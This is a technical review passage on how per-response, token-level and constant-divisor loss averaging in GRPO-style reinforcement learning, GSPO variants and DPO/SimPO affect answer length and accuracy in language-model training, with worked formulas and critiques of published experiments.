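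Updating a neural network on one answer can also change others, because answers share opening tokens and all questions share the same network weights. This calculation instead assumes that each answer is adjusted separately. If the policy learns from wrong answers to start another check instead of stopping, it may do the same in answers that turn out correct, though this would have to be tested.

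### Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues call their correction Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It removes the factor 1/|o| and the division by the group's standard deviation, so the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean. In code, the loss is the sum over tokens divided by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the policy may generate. With a limit of 3,000, every token in every answer gets 1/3,000 of that answer's advantage. The choice of constant affects only the overall size of the gradient.

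One objection is that a baseline should not depend on the answer it judges, and the group's mean includes that answer's own reward. Liu and colleagues show that this is harmless. The reward minus the group's mean equals (G − 1)/G times the reward minus the mean of the other answers, which is a valid baseline. With eight answers per question, every advantage is 7/8 of the unbiased value, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference. (The formula in their appendix still shows the standard deviation, apparently by mistake, since the equivalence holds only without it.)

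Their argument against dividing by the standard deviation concerns question difficulty, not response length. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a proportion p of correct answers, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is small when nearly all answers are correct or nearly all are wrong. Dividing by it therefore gives very easy and very hard questions more weight than the policy gradient would. For example, if one of 16 answers is correct, the absolute advantages add up to 23% of the total for a question with eight correct answers. Dividing by the standard deviation raises this to 48%, about twice what it should be.

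### Training with and without the division

To test the correction, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model from Alibaba, on competition problems from the MATH dataset. A program gave a reward of 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise, so no reward model could introduce a preference for length. They evaluated the results on the mathematics benchmarks AIME 2024, AMC, MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

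Answers lengthened as rewards rose under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. When the reward gains slowed, answers kept growing under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited their length. On the benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter under Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was no lower. Liu and colleagues saw a similar difference with Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, which they first trained on additional mathematical text. Under GRPO, its accuracy and answer length rose together, which could easily be mistaken for the model learning to reason at length. Dr. GRPO reduced the growth in length.

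These curves are good evidence that something in GRPO's normalisation lengthens answers late in training. They are weaker evidence about the factor 1/|o|, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation, and the experiment does not separate the two changes. The second change reduces the weight of the hardest questions, which may well have the longest answers.

In the paper's headline result, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, up from 16.7% before training. The paper doesn't report a matching GRPO run, so this result can't show whether Dr. GRPO improves accuracy more than GRPO does.

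### The same division in PPO code

PPO's objective, as Liu and colleagues write it, sums the loss over a response's tokens without dividing by the number of tokens. They checked five open-source PPO implementations for language models (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero), and all five divided the loss by response length. The practice predates GRPO, so it cannot have originated with DeepSeek's formula.

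Liu and colleagues suspect that the division by response length came from pretraining code. In pretraining, developers pack text into blocks of a fixed number of tokens, so averaging the loss over a block divides it by a constant. The same averaging in reinforcement learning divides by a number that varies from answer to answer. Their guess is plausible because a function that averages over tokens looks correct in both places.

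At least one of the five libraries, verl, has since made the division optional. *λ-GRPO* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used two of verl's loss settings, one that averages within each answer first and one that averages over all tokens together.

The audit also affects how to read earlier reports of growing answers. SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero both reported such growth with PPO, but their code contained the same divisor as GRPO, so their results don't show that the growth is unrelated to it.

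The division may do more harm in PPO than in GRPO. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems it could not solve, so every answer received a reward of −0.5. The loss fell as the answers grew longer.

Their explanation involves λ, a PPO setting that controls how strongly a reward at the end of an answer affects earlier tokens. At the usual value of 0.95, the effect shrinks by 5% with each token further back, so the total is about 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times the reward, however long the answer is. PPO code then averages over all T tokens, which gives roughly 20R / T, where R is the final reward minus the value network's last prediction. If R is negative, a longer answer has a smaller loss.

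Fatemi and colleagues call their plot "direct evidence" that minimising the loss drives the growth in length. That is too strong, because their formula implies that the loss will fall as answers get longer, whatever the cause. Still, the experiment shows that the division should matter most when every reward is negative, because there are then no correct answers to create pressure towards shorter answers.

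GRPO behaves differently on such problems because the reward produces no update when every answer in a group is wrong. When Fatemi and colleagues tried GRPO on unsolvable problems, the policy loss stayed at zero. The shortest answers still became much shorter, which they attribute to the KL penalty.

### Do correct and wrong answers offset one another?

In a group with mixed results, GRPO's positive and negative advantages add up to zero. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) shows that correct and wrong answers therefore have equal total weight when the loss is averaged over each answer's own tokens, but not when it is averaged over all tokens together.

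Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, conclude from a similar argument that the length bias has little effect in GRPO. They say that the contributions of positive and negative samples are "generally balanced", but they do not measure this. They consider the bias more serious in GSPO, a related algorithm. The four-answer example supports their conclusion for overall length, since the two effects cancelled exactly. But wrong answers can still grow while correct ones shrink, so users would wait longer for wrong answers.

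The same paper also claims that low accuracy pushes answers to be longer and high accuracy pushes them to be shorter. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) makes a similar claim about hard training sets, where it expects answers to lengthen until the model solves most of the questions. Both claims overlook the centring of advantages, which balances the total weight of correct and wrong answers even if the wrong ones favour length and are numerous. With one correct answer in a group of eight, the correct answer has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38, so the seven wrong answers together have the same weight as the correct one. If correct and wrong answers have the same distribution of lengths, dividing by length produces no net pressure on length at any level of accuracy.

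Hard questions may still lengthen answers for another reason, if longer reasoning is more likely to solve them. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained a vision-language model with GSPO and found that its answers got shorter on one dataset but longer when they added a second with harder mathematics, although the loss function was the same.

Fatemi and colleagues dispute the original analysis more directly. They object that a longer answer increases the numerator as well as the denominator, because the loss sums over more tokens before dividing by their number. This is true of the value of the loss, which on-policy is −A for each answer, whatever its length.

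However, the objection is only partly right about the gradient, which training follows. The summed gradient grows with response length, but too slowly to cancel the division by length. When the policy samples its own tokens, their gradient contributions are uncorrelated, so if they are of similar size, their sum grows with the square root of length. A 400-token answer then has about twice the total gradient of a 100-token answer before division by length, and about half after it.

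Fatemi and colleagues attribute the length bias to the end marker rather than the divisor. When the advantage is negative, the update lowers the probability of stopping where the answer stopped, which they consider enough to encourage longer answers. But the same update also lowers the probability of every token that the policy wrote instead of stopping earlier, which encourages shorter answers. For two correct answers of different lengths, they derive a condition under which the shorter one is reinforced more strongly. That condition contains the ratio of the two lengths, which comes from the factor 1/|o| that they set out to defend. They agree with Liu and colleagues about the direction of the bias in both cases.

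### How much of the growth it explains

The strongest evidence against a large role for the bias is in the appendix of *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* itself. Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to R1-Zero and its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and measured the average answer length in characters.

| Answers | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
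| Wrong | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

The ratio between the lengths of wrong and correct answers barely changed, from 1.67 to 1.65. If the factor 1/|o| were the main cause of the growth, wrong answers should have lengthened much more than correct ones. The comparison is rough because R1-Zero solves harder questions than the base model does, which adds long answers to the correct group, and because the figures leave out answers that reached the length limit. But correct answers grew eightfold, which is hard to attribute to a term that favours short correct answers unless habits learned from wrong answers spread very widely.

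The table also shows that wrong answers were already 67% longer than correct ones before any reinforcement learning, so a length gap is weak evidence that the loss is biased. Fatemi and colleagues found gaps in models with very different training. On MATH500, correct answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,518 tokens and wrong ones 11,519, while those from Microsoft's Phi-4 averaged 529 and 1,107. Harder questions call for longer answers and produce more mistakes, as Liu and colleagues point out, so a gap would appear even with an unbiased loss.

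Changes during training are more informative. *R²PO* (2026) reports answer lengths on 100 school mathematics questions before and after 100 steps of GRPO. Correct answers stayed at 212 tokens on average, while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295. This increase is in the expected direction, but it is only 5%, and the sample is small.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) finds that a fine-tuning method produces longer outputs when it trains on both correct and wrong answers than when it trains only on correct ones. This is consistent with the bias, but it does not separate the effect of the divisor from the effect of training on wrong answers.

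*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compared per-response averaging with averaging over all tokens under matched conditions. Per-response averaging made training unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and wrong answers became much longer than correct ones, but training was stable on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

The paper attributes the difference to how much answers to the same prompt vary in length. Early in training, the standard deviation of these lengths was 110% of the mean for the base model and 45% for the distilled one. This agrees with the algebra, in which the bias depends on the spread of lengths. It would explain why researchers disagree about how serious the problem is, since some train base models and others start from models that already reason at length.

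An unsuccessful replication of GFPO in the same paper gives some causal support. GFPO is meant to shorten answers by sampling 16 and training only on the eight shortest. This goes further than dividing by length because the longest answers get no weight. In both models tested, answers grew longer than they did without the filter, especially late in training. The researchers suggest this happened because the policy no longer learned from its long wrong answers. However, the filter also removed long correct answers, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of removing the wrong ones.

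Answers can also grow without per-response averaging. In preliminary runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the same researchers used a setup based on DAPO, which averages over all tokens. When they made one update per batch of sampled answers, length rose throughout training. When they split a larger batch into many updates, length and accuracy both fell. They link the fall to a growing mismatch between the software that samples answers and the software that trains on them. Since changing batch sizes reversed the trend, a length curve from a single training run is weak evidence of why length changed.

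### Effects on accuracy

In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) updated a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model using only its correct answers or only its wrong ones, so that the two could not offset one another. They computed advantages as usual before discarding the other answers, and tested both standard GRPO and the correction by Liu and colleagues. The last column shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on AIME 2024 when its answers were limited to 8,192 tokens instead of 32,768.

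| Training answers | Loss | AIME 2024 accuracy | Loss of accuracy under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong only | Standard GRPO | 34.95% | 5.26 |
| Wrong only | Corrected | 33.18% | 4.90 |
| Correct only | Standard GRPO | 34.01% | 3.75 |
| Correct only | Corrected | 33.65% | 3.70 |

Models that trained on wrong answers depended more on long outputs, but most of that difference remained after the correction, so the divisor explains little of it. The measure covers only answers that would have been correct with more space, so it could miss the growth in wrong answers that the algebra predicts. The correction did not raise accuracy in either setting.

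Wang and colleagues found equally small differences when they trained three Qwen2.5 models with each of verl's two settings. They left out Dr. GRPO because, apart from the standard deviation, it differs from averaging over all tokens only by a factor that is the same for every answer in a group. Average accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks was 35.9% with per-response averaging and 36.5% with token averaging for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 42.8% and 42.6% for the 3-billion model, and 51.8% and 51.9% for the 7-billion model. Answers in these runs were capped at 2,048 tokens, which left little room for runaway growth. The main practical reason to remove the division is to avoid spending compute on long wrong answers, and the gain is probably largest for base models whose answers still vary widely in length.

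## Token averages and whole-response ratios

DAPO, the GRPO variant that discards groups of all-correct or all-wrong answers, also drops the division by each answer's own length. It adds up the terms for every token in the group and divides once by the group's total number of tokens, N:

J = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_t min(ρ_i,t · A_i, clip(ρ_i,t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i), where N = |o₁| + … + |o_G|

For an on-policy update, this gives

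∇J = (1/N) Σ_i A_i · ∇ log π(o_i | q)

Every answer in the group now has the same divisor, so the update is the ordinary policy gradient for that question multiplied by 1/N. But N differs between questions. If the answers to one question total 1,600 tokens and those to another total 16,000, each answer to the second question gets a tenth of the weight. Harder questions tend to have longer answers, so they count for less. *ARLArena* (2026) defines token averaging for AI agents as dividing by the number of tokens in the whole batch, which gives all questions in an update the same divisor.

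### Balancing correct and wrong answers

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* objects to per-response averaging, but *Balanced Aggregation* finds a different fault in token averaging, which gives more weight to whichever group of answers, correct or wrong, contains more tokens. Suppose there are four correct answers averaging 100 tokens and four wrong ones averaging 300, with advantages of +1 and −1. The correct answers contain 400 of the 1,600 tokens, so they get 25% of the weight and the wrong answers get 75%. Under per-response averaging, each would get 50%.

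The paper's remedy is to average over tokens separately for correct and wrong answers, then combine the two averages according to the number of answers on each side:

J = (k/G) · J₊ + ((G − k)/G) · J₋

Here k is the number of correct answers, and J₊ and J₋ are the token averages for correct and wrong answers. In the example, each token in a correct answer gets a weight of 1/800 and each token in a wrong answer gets 1/2,400, while token averaging gives every token 1/1,600.

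Balanced Aggregation differs from per-response averaging only when response lengths vary within a side. If the four wrong answers have 100, 200, 300 and 600 tokens, the longest gets half of the wrong side's weight under Balanced Aggregation and a quarter under per-response averaging.

Balanced Aggregation in effect divides each correct answer's advantage by the mean length of the group's correct answers, and each incorrect answer's advantage by the mean length of the incorrect ones. If a group has only one correct answer, that mean is the answer's own length, so Balanced Aggregation treats the answer exactly as GRPO does. On hard questions, where a single success is common, a short correct answer therefore again gets a larger update per token than a long one would.

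### Bias or variance

The policy gradient also has one term per token, so wrong answers make up 75% of its terms too, and by that standard the 75% share is not an error. But the share overstates their influence, because an answer's total gradient grows roughly with the square root of its length. Wrong answers therefore account for about 63% of the combined gradient size.

With right-or-wrong rewards, the relative weight given to correct and wrong answers does not affect the expected direction of the update. The probabilities of a correct and a wrong answer add up to one, so anything that raises one lowers the other equally. Reinforcing correct answers and discouraging wrong ones therefore move the policy in the same direction on average. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (Schwab, 2026) proves that weights which are constant among correct answers and constant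 among wrong ones change only the size of the expected update. The paper studies algorithms that sample one answer per question, but the algebra also works for repeated samples of a single question. It holds only approximately for token averaging and Balanced Aggregation, because both compute their divisors from the sampled answers.

The proof does not cover per-response averaging, which gives different weights to correct answers of different lengths. In Schwab's counterexample, a policy gives a 100-step wrong answer with probability 0.1, a one-step correct answer with probability 0.1, and a 100-step correct answer with probability 0.8. After a small expected update with division by length, the long correct answer loses 17 units of probability, the short one gains 14, and the wrong answer gains 3, so the policy becomes less accurate even though every reward is correct.

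With these probabilities, the reversal happens only if the long answers are more than about 33 times as long as the short one, which is probably uncommon among answers to one question. A temporary loss of reward may not matter much either. In a simulated training run, Schwab found that with division by length, reward first fell, then recovered and overtook the reward from learning without it.

A milder version of the problem appears in *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), which trains a model to find objects in crowded images. Outputs that list fewer objects are shorter, and early in training they are more likely to have a positive advantage. Per-response averaging gives their tokens more weight, which pushes the model to list fewer objects. The project uses Dr. GRPO's fixed divisor instead. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) found that length normalisation in on-policy training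 left training stable but worsened performance.

Balanced Aggregation may still help by reducing variance. Suppose the variance of an answer's gradient is proportional to its length. In the example with 100 and 300 tokens, the shorter, correct answers then give a less noisy estimate of the same direction. Balanced Aggregation weights each correct answer three times as heavily as each wrong one, which reduces the variance by 25% for an expected step of the same size.

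*VL Norm* (2025) weights the answers' gradients to minimise the variance of the combined gradient without introducing bias. Its setting α runs from Dr. GRPO's equal weights at 0 to the minimum-variance weights at 1, and the paper finds values below 1 useful because long answers then contribute more. But if variance is proportional to length, the minimum-variance weights are proportional to 1/|o|, as in per-response averaging. These weights are unbiased only if answers of every length have the same expected gradient, and Schwab's example violates that assumption.

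Agents make the variance problem worse because a failed search or repeated inspection can make one attempt many times longer than the rest. *EviRover* (2026) argues against token averaging for this reason. If 15 attempts have 1,000 tokens each and one has 10,000, the long attempt has 40% of the tokens. If token gradients are uncorrelated and advantages are equal in size, it also contributes 40% of the update's variance. This imbalance is a good reason to limit the influence of long attempts, but it does not make token averaging biased.

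The equivalence between the two sides also depends on sampling answers from the current policy. When developers make several updates from the same answers, clipping and policy drift can affect correct and wrong answers differently. The weight on wrong answers may then change the direction of training as well as its noise.

### Experiments with Balanced Aggregation

*Balanced Aggregation* compares the three averages on two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B with answers capped at 2,048 tokens and Qwen3-1.7B with answers capped at 8,192. The researchers trained each model on two mathematics datasets for 500 steps, with 16 answers per question. They tested it on five mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark. The table gives average accuracy at its peak during training and at the last step.

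| Dataset and model | Per-response averaging | Token averaging | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.8%, then 34.5% | 36.0%, then 33.6% | 36.3%, then 34.2% |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | 49.5%, then 44.8% | 48.8%, then 43.6% | 49.3%, then 47.0% |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.1%, then 31.7% | 35.4%, then 32.9% | 34.2%, then 33.2% |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | 48.1%, then 46.1% | 48.4%, then 43.5% | 48.8%, then 46.4% |

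Balanced Aggregation had the highest final accuracy in three of the four settings, although two of those leads were only about 0.3 points. The methods differed more clearly in how far accuracy fell from its peak, which averaged 3.7 points with token averaging, 2.6 with per-response averaging and 2.0 with Balanced Aggregation. The paper gives no error bars, so even this ordering is tentative.

The paper concludes that token averaging suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B and per-response averaging suits Qwen3-1.7B, which holds in six of the eight comparisons in the table. It attributes the difference to the models' answer lengths. Lengths varied more for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which makes it harmful to weight every answer equally, and the length gap between correct and wrong answers was larger for Qwen3-1.7B. This explanation is plausible, but it cannot be established from only two models, which also had different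 length limits.

The researchers also plot the training loss, which stays well above zero under token averaging and close to zero under the alternatives. They take this to confirm that token averaging skews the gradient. However, the on-policy loss depends only on the lengths and advantages. In the example with 400 correct and 1,200 wrong tokens, token averaging gives −(400 − 1,200) / 1,600 = +0.5. The other two methods give zero because GRPO's advantages sum to zero. The plot therefore confirms that wrong answers are longer, but it is not evidence that their weight in the gradient does harm.

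### GSPO's length exponent

Token and per-response averaging both keep a separate ratio ρ for every token. These ratios are noisy, particularly in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. A small update can change which sub-networks a token uses, so its probability may jump. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore uses one ratio for the whole answer:

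s_i = (π(o_i | q) / π_old(o_i | q))^(1/|o_i|)

GSPO raises the whole-response likelihood ratio to the power of 1/length, which gives the exponential of the average log-ratio per token. The exponent keeps the ratio in a manageable range. If log-probability has risen by an average of 0.01 per token, a 100-token response is now e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely as before, and a 1,000-token response is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as likely. GSPO assigns both a ratio of about 1.01.

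Clipping then lets the probability of a longer answer change by a larger factor. With an upper limit of 1.0025 on s, GSPO stops reinforcing a correct 100-token answer once it is 1.28 times as likely as before, but a correct 1,000-token answer only once it is about 12 times as likely.

The exponent has another effect when the algorithm differentiates the ratio:

∇s_i = s_i · (1/|o_i|) · ∇ log π(o_i | q)

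GSPO never explicitly averages over tokens, but its gradient still contains the factor 1/|o|, where |o| is the number of tokens in the answer. In an on-policy update, the whole-response ratio s equals 1, so each answer has the same weight A / |o| as in GRPO.

### LUSPO

In their paper on Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization (LUSPO), Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO and GSPO, changing only the loss function. Answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. Both methods divide by length, so that division alone cannot explain the difference.

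The paper's explanation is that GSPO's clipping upsets the balance between correct and wrong answers. GSPO clips whole answers, so it discards many more tokens than GRPO does. In the paper's setup, it stops reinforcing a correct answer when s exceeds 1.0025 and stops discouraging a wrong one when s falls below 0.998. The lower limit is closer to 1, so GSPO discards more wrong answers, and the correct ones dominate the update. Dividing by length favours the shorter correct answers, so the policy learns to write less. This mechanism makes sense, but the paper doesn't give clipping rates for correct and wrong answers.

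The researchers claim that high accuracy shortens answers and low accuracy lengthens them, but they overlook the fact that GSPO, like GRPO, centres advantages. Centring gives the correct and wrong answers equal total weight before clipping. If clipping then removes a quarter of the correct answers' weight and half of the wrong answers', the correct answers have 60% of what remains, whether one answer in eight was correct or seven. Accuracy can affect whether answers get longer or shorter only indirectly, for example by changing which answers GSPO clips.

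LUSPO multiplies each answer's GSPO loss by the answer's length, which cancels the 1/|o| in the gradient and removes the built-in preference for short correct answers. It keeps GSPO's ratio and clipping, so an imbalance between correct and wrong answers can remain. In an on-policy update, LUSPO's gradient is the ordinary policy gradient.

| Model and benchmark | GSPO | LUSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, AIME 2024 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
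| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, average of four benchmarks | 37.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 76.7% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 59.2% | 76.3% |

These are large gains, but LUSPO's answers were also much longer, averaging 3,940 tokens instead of 2,611 for the smaller model and 11,014 instead of 6,757 for the larger one. The researchers regard faster growth in length as a sign of greater capability. A comparison at equal token budgets would be needed to tell how much of the gain came from better reasoning per token.

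The text-only comparison also has no GRPO baseline. The vision-language comparison does, and average accuracy across its six benchmarks was 44.0% for GRPO, 43.6% for GSPO and 45.6% for LUSPO. LUSPO came first on only four of the six, so the claim that it "consistently outperforms" both is too strong. On DynaMath it came last, with 24.6% against GSPO's 25.9%, but the paper's table misprints this loss as a gain of 0.7 points.

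Adding the harder mathematics problems to the training data stopped GSPO's answers from shrinking, but LUSPO still scored higher on average, at 45.9% to GSPO's 43.6%. Preventing the collapse in length therefore cannot be LUSPO's only benefit.

### ReSPO

LUSPO removes the division from the gradient but keeps the exponent in the ratio. Chen, Ban and Hsieh (2026), in *ReSPO*, object to the exponent, and credit the argument to the paper that introduced VESPO, an earlier method. The true ratio W = π(o | q) / π_old(o | q) corrects for sampling an answer from an outdated policy. Raising W to the power 1/|o| weakens that correction as answers get longer, and almost eliminates it for a 1,000-token answer. Two answers can then receive the same weight even though their probabilities have changed by very different amounts.

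ReSPO uses W without the exponent. Since W can be enormous, the method passes it through a smooth function instead of clipping it:

- for answers with a positive advantage, the weight is (1 + W)/2 · e^(1 − W)
- for answers with a negative advantage, it is √W · e^(2(1 − √W))

Both functions equal 1 when the policy has not changed. The table gives their values for an average log-ratio of +0.01 or −0.01 per token, without GSPO's clipping or its division by length.

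| Log-ratio per token | Tokens | True ratio W | GSPO's ratio | ReSPO, positive advantage | ReSPO, negative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | 100 | 2.7 | 1.01 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| +0.01 | 1,000 | 22,000 | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −0.01 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| −0.01 | 1,000 | 0.000045 | 0.99 | 1.36 | 0.05 |

As the last row shows, when an answer has become very unlikely, ReSPO is designed to keep its weight high if it is correct, so the policy can relearn it, and to give it little weight if it is wrong.

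Chen and colleagues tested this on two Qwen3 base models, making 8, 16 or 32 updates from each batch of sampled answers. More updates per batch let the policy drift further from the policy that generated the answers. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | VESPO | ReSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 8 | 28.4% | 29.6% | 35.3% | 34.8% |
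| 1.7 billion parameters | 16 | 30.5% | 30.2% | 33.5% | 34.3% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 32 | 28.3% | 29.0% | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| 30 billion parameters | 8 | 49.0% | 49.7% | 49.2% | 49.5% |
| 30 billion parameters | 16 | 47.7% | 48.6% | 49.3% | 52.5% |
| 30 billion parameters | 32 | 49.2% | 46.2% | 49.3% | 51.2% |

With 16 or 32 updates per batch, ReSPO leads GSPO by about four to five and a half points, and each average has a standard error of 1.3 to 1.8 points. Its lead over VESPO is mostly within that uncertainty. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the exponent, because ReSPO also replaces clipping. A run with ReSPO's functions and GSPO's length-normalised ratio would separate the two changes.

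Training with ReSPO also depends on length. Small changes in token probabilities accumulate over an answer, so long answers reach extreme values of W more often. In a diagnostic run with 32 updates per batch, 22.8% of correct answers had fallen below 37% of their original probability, but these received 38.5% of the weight given to correct answers. They tended to be longer than average. Over the first 16 batches, the mean length of correct answers rose by 43% under ReSPO and by 10% under VESPO. Chen and colleagues interpret this as early learning from long reasoning, which may be right, but the weighting would encourage longer correct answers anyway.

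### The schemes compared

The table gives the factor that multiplies each answer's summed token gradient, before any clipping. T̄ is the mean length of the answers in the same group (correct or wrong), and C is a constant. The last column compares each scheme with the ordinary policy gradient.

| Scheme | Factor | What it holds equal | Answers that gain weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, per-response averaging | A / (G · \|o\|) | Token weight of each answer | Short ones |
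| DAPO, token averaging | A / N | Weight of each token in a group | None within a group; short-answer questions if N is per group |
| Dr. GRPO, constant divisor | A / C | Weight of each token in training | None |
| Balanced Aggregation | A / (G · T̄) | Average token weight per answer on both sides | Those on the side with shorter answers |
| GSPO | s · A / (G · \|o\|) | Clipping limits on the average log-ratio | Short ones |
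| LUSPO | s · A / G | Weight of each token, apart from s | None on-policy |
| ReSPO | weight(W) · A / G | The function of W at every length | Off-policy, correct ones that have become less likely, often long ones |

The ReSPO row gives the formula as derived. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues divided by the number of tokens in the whole batch to make training more stable. This division rescales every answer in a batch equally.

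Descriptions of these schemes often contradict one another. *ARLArena* calls token averaging length-invariant because every token counts equally, while *EviRover* calls the same formula length-biased because long attempts have more tokens.

Per-response averaging divides by each answer's length, so it spreads a long wrong answer's penalty thinly over many tokens. Under token averaging, each of those tokens gets the full penalty. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes the thinly spread penalty but wrongly attributes it to token averaging. He therefore recommends per-response averaging when answers get longer without becoming more accurate. He also writes that Dr. GRPO "was built to remove" this bias, but Dr. GRPO removes the division by answer length that he recommends.

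Verma also advises developers to check which average their training code uses, which is sensible because the descriptions often conflict. But if the growth in length comes from wrong answers, switching to per-response averaging would weaken the penalty on the longest of them.

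## Summed and averaged log-probabilities in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model and without sampling new answers during training. It computes a reward from the policy's own log-probabilities, so the choice between summing and averaging them over tokens affects both the reward and the weight of each answer in the update.

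### The implicit reward

DPO starts from the usual RLHF objective, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For any reward R, the policy that maximises this objective is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

This policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

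R(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one score from the other. DPO puts the policy under training in place of π* and minimises

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where r(x, y) = β · Σ_t log(π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t))

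The implicit reward r is β times a sum of log-ratios, one per token. A log-ratio is positive when the policy gives a token a higher probability than the reference model does.

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, works through an example pair with β = 0.1. The chosen answer has a log-probability of −15.3 under the policy and −16.1 under the reference model, so its implicit reward is +0.08. The rejected answer has log-probabilities of −12.8 and −12.5, so its implicit reward is −0.03. The policy still assigns the rejected answer about twelve times the probability of the chosen one, but the chosen one has the higher implicit reward because that reward depends only on the change in log-probability from the reference model.

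### Small log-ratios add up

Suppose every token in two answers has the same log-ratio. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are:

| Log-ratio per token | 100-token answer | 400-token answer | Predicted chance that the longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.02 | +0.2 | +0.8 | 65% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.02 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 35% |

Summing per-token log-ratios favours the longer answer when they are positive and the shorter one when they are negative. The relative lengths of the chosen and rejected answers influence which happens. Adding δ to every token's log-ratio changes the reward gap in a pair by βδ(L_chosen − L_rejected), where L is length in tokens. If chosen answers are longer on average, a small positive δ lowers the loss; if rejected answers are longer, a small negative δ lowers it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) also states that DPO's gradient encourages verbosity when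 chosen answers are systematically longer.

Although a policy cannot make every token more likely, it can lengthen its answers by making the end marker less likely. If it stops with a probability of 1% at each position, its answers average 100 tokens. Halving that probability doubles the average to 200 tokens but raises the log-ratio of every other token by only 0.005. With β = 0.1, this changes the reward gap between two answers by 0.05 when their lengths differ by 100 tokens. The end marker's own log-ratio falls by 0.69 in both answers, so it does not affect the gap. The policy's answers can therefore double in length while its implicit reward on the training pairs hardly depends on length.

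### SimPO's average log-probability

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model and divide by length:

r(x, y) = (β / L) · log π(y | x)

The loss also requires the chosen answer's reward to exceed the rejected one's by a margin γ. One reason for averaging log-probabilities is that it brings the reward closer to the measure that guides generation. After DPO training, the rejected answer had the higher average log-probability in almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly.

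Length-normalised DPO keeps the reference model but averages the log-ratios instead of summing them. The following example compares the possible rewards, leaving out β. The policy gives answer A a log-probability of −50 and answer B −80, while the reference model gives them −55 and −88.

| Reward | A, 100 tokens | B, 200 tokens | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | −50 | −80 | A |
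| Average log-probability (SimPO) | −0.50 | −0.40 | B |
| Summed log-ratio (DPO) | +5 | +8 | B |
| Average log-ratio (length-normalised DPO) | +0.05 | +0.04 | A |

Averaging the log-probabilities instead of summing them reverses the ranking in favour of the longer answer when there is no reference model, and in favour of the shorter answer when there is one.

### Length growth under DPO

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) ran the first experiments on length in DPO, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH) and on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. Chosen answers were only 5% longer than rejected ones on HH and 8% longer on TL;DR, but the DPO policies produced answers about twice as long on average as those in the data. A smaller β led to longer answers.

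Park and colleagues then subtracted a penalty of α per token from the reward in the RLHF objective. Repeating DPO's derivation with this penalty gives the loss

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) + α(L_chosen − L_rejected))

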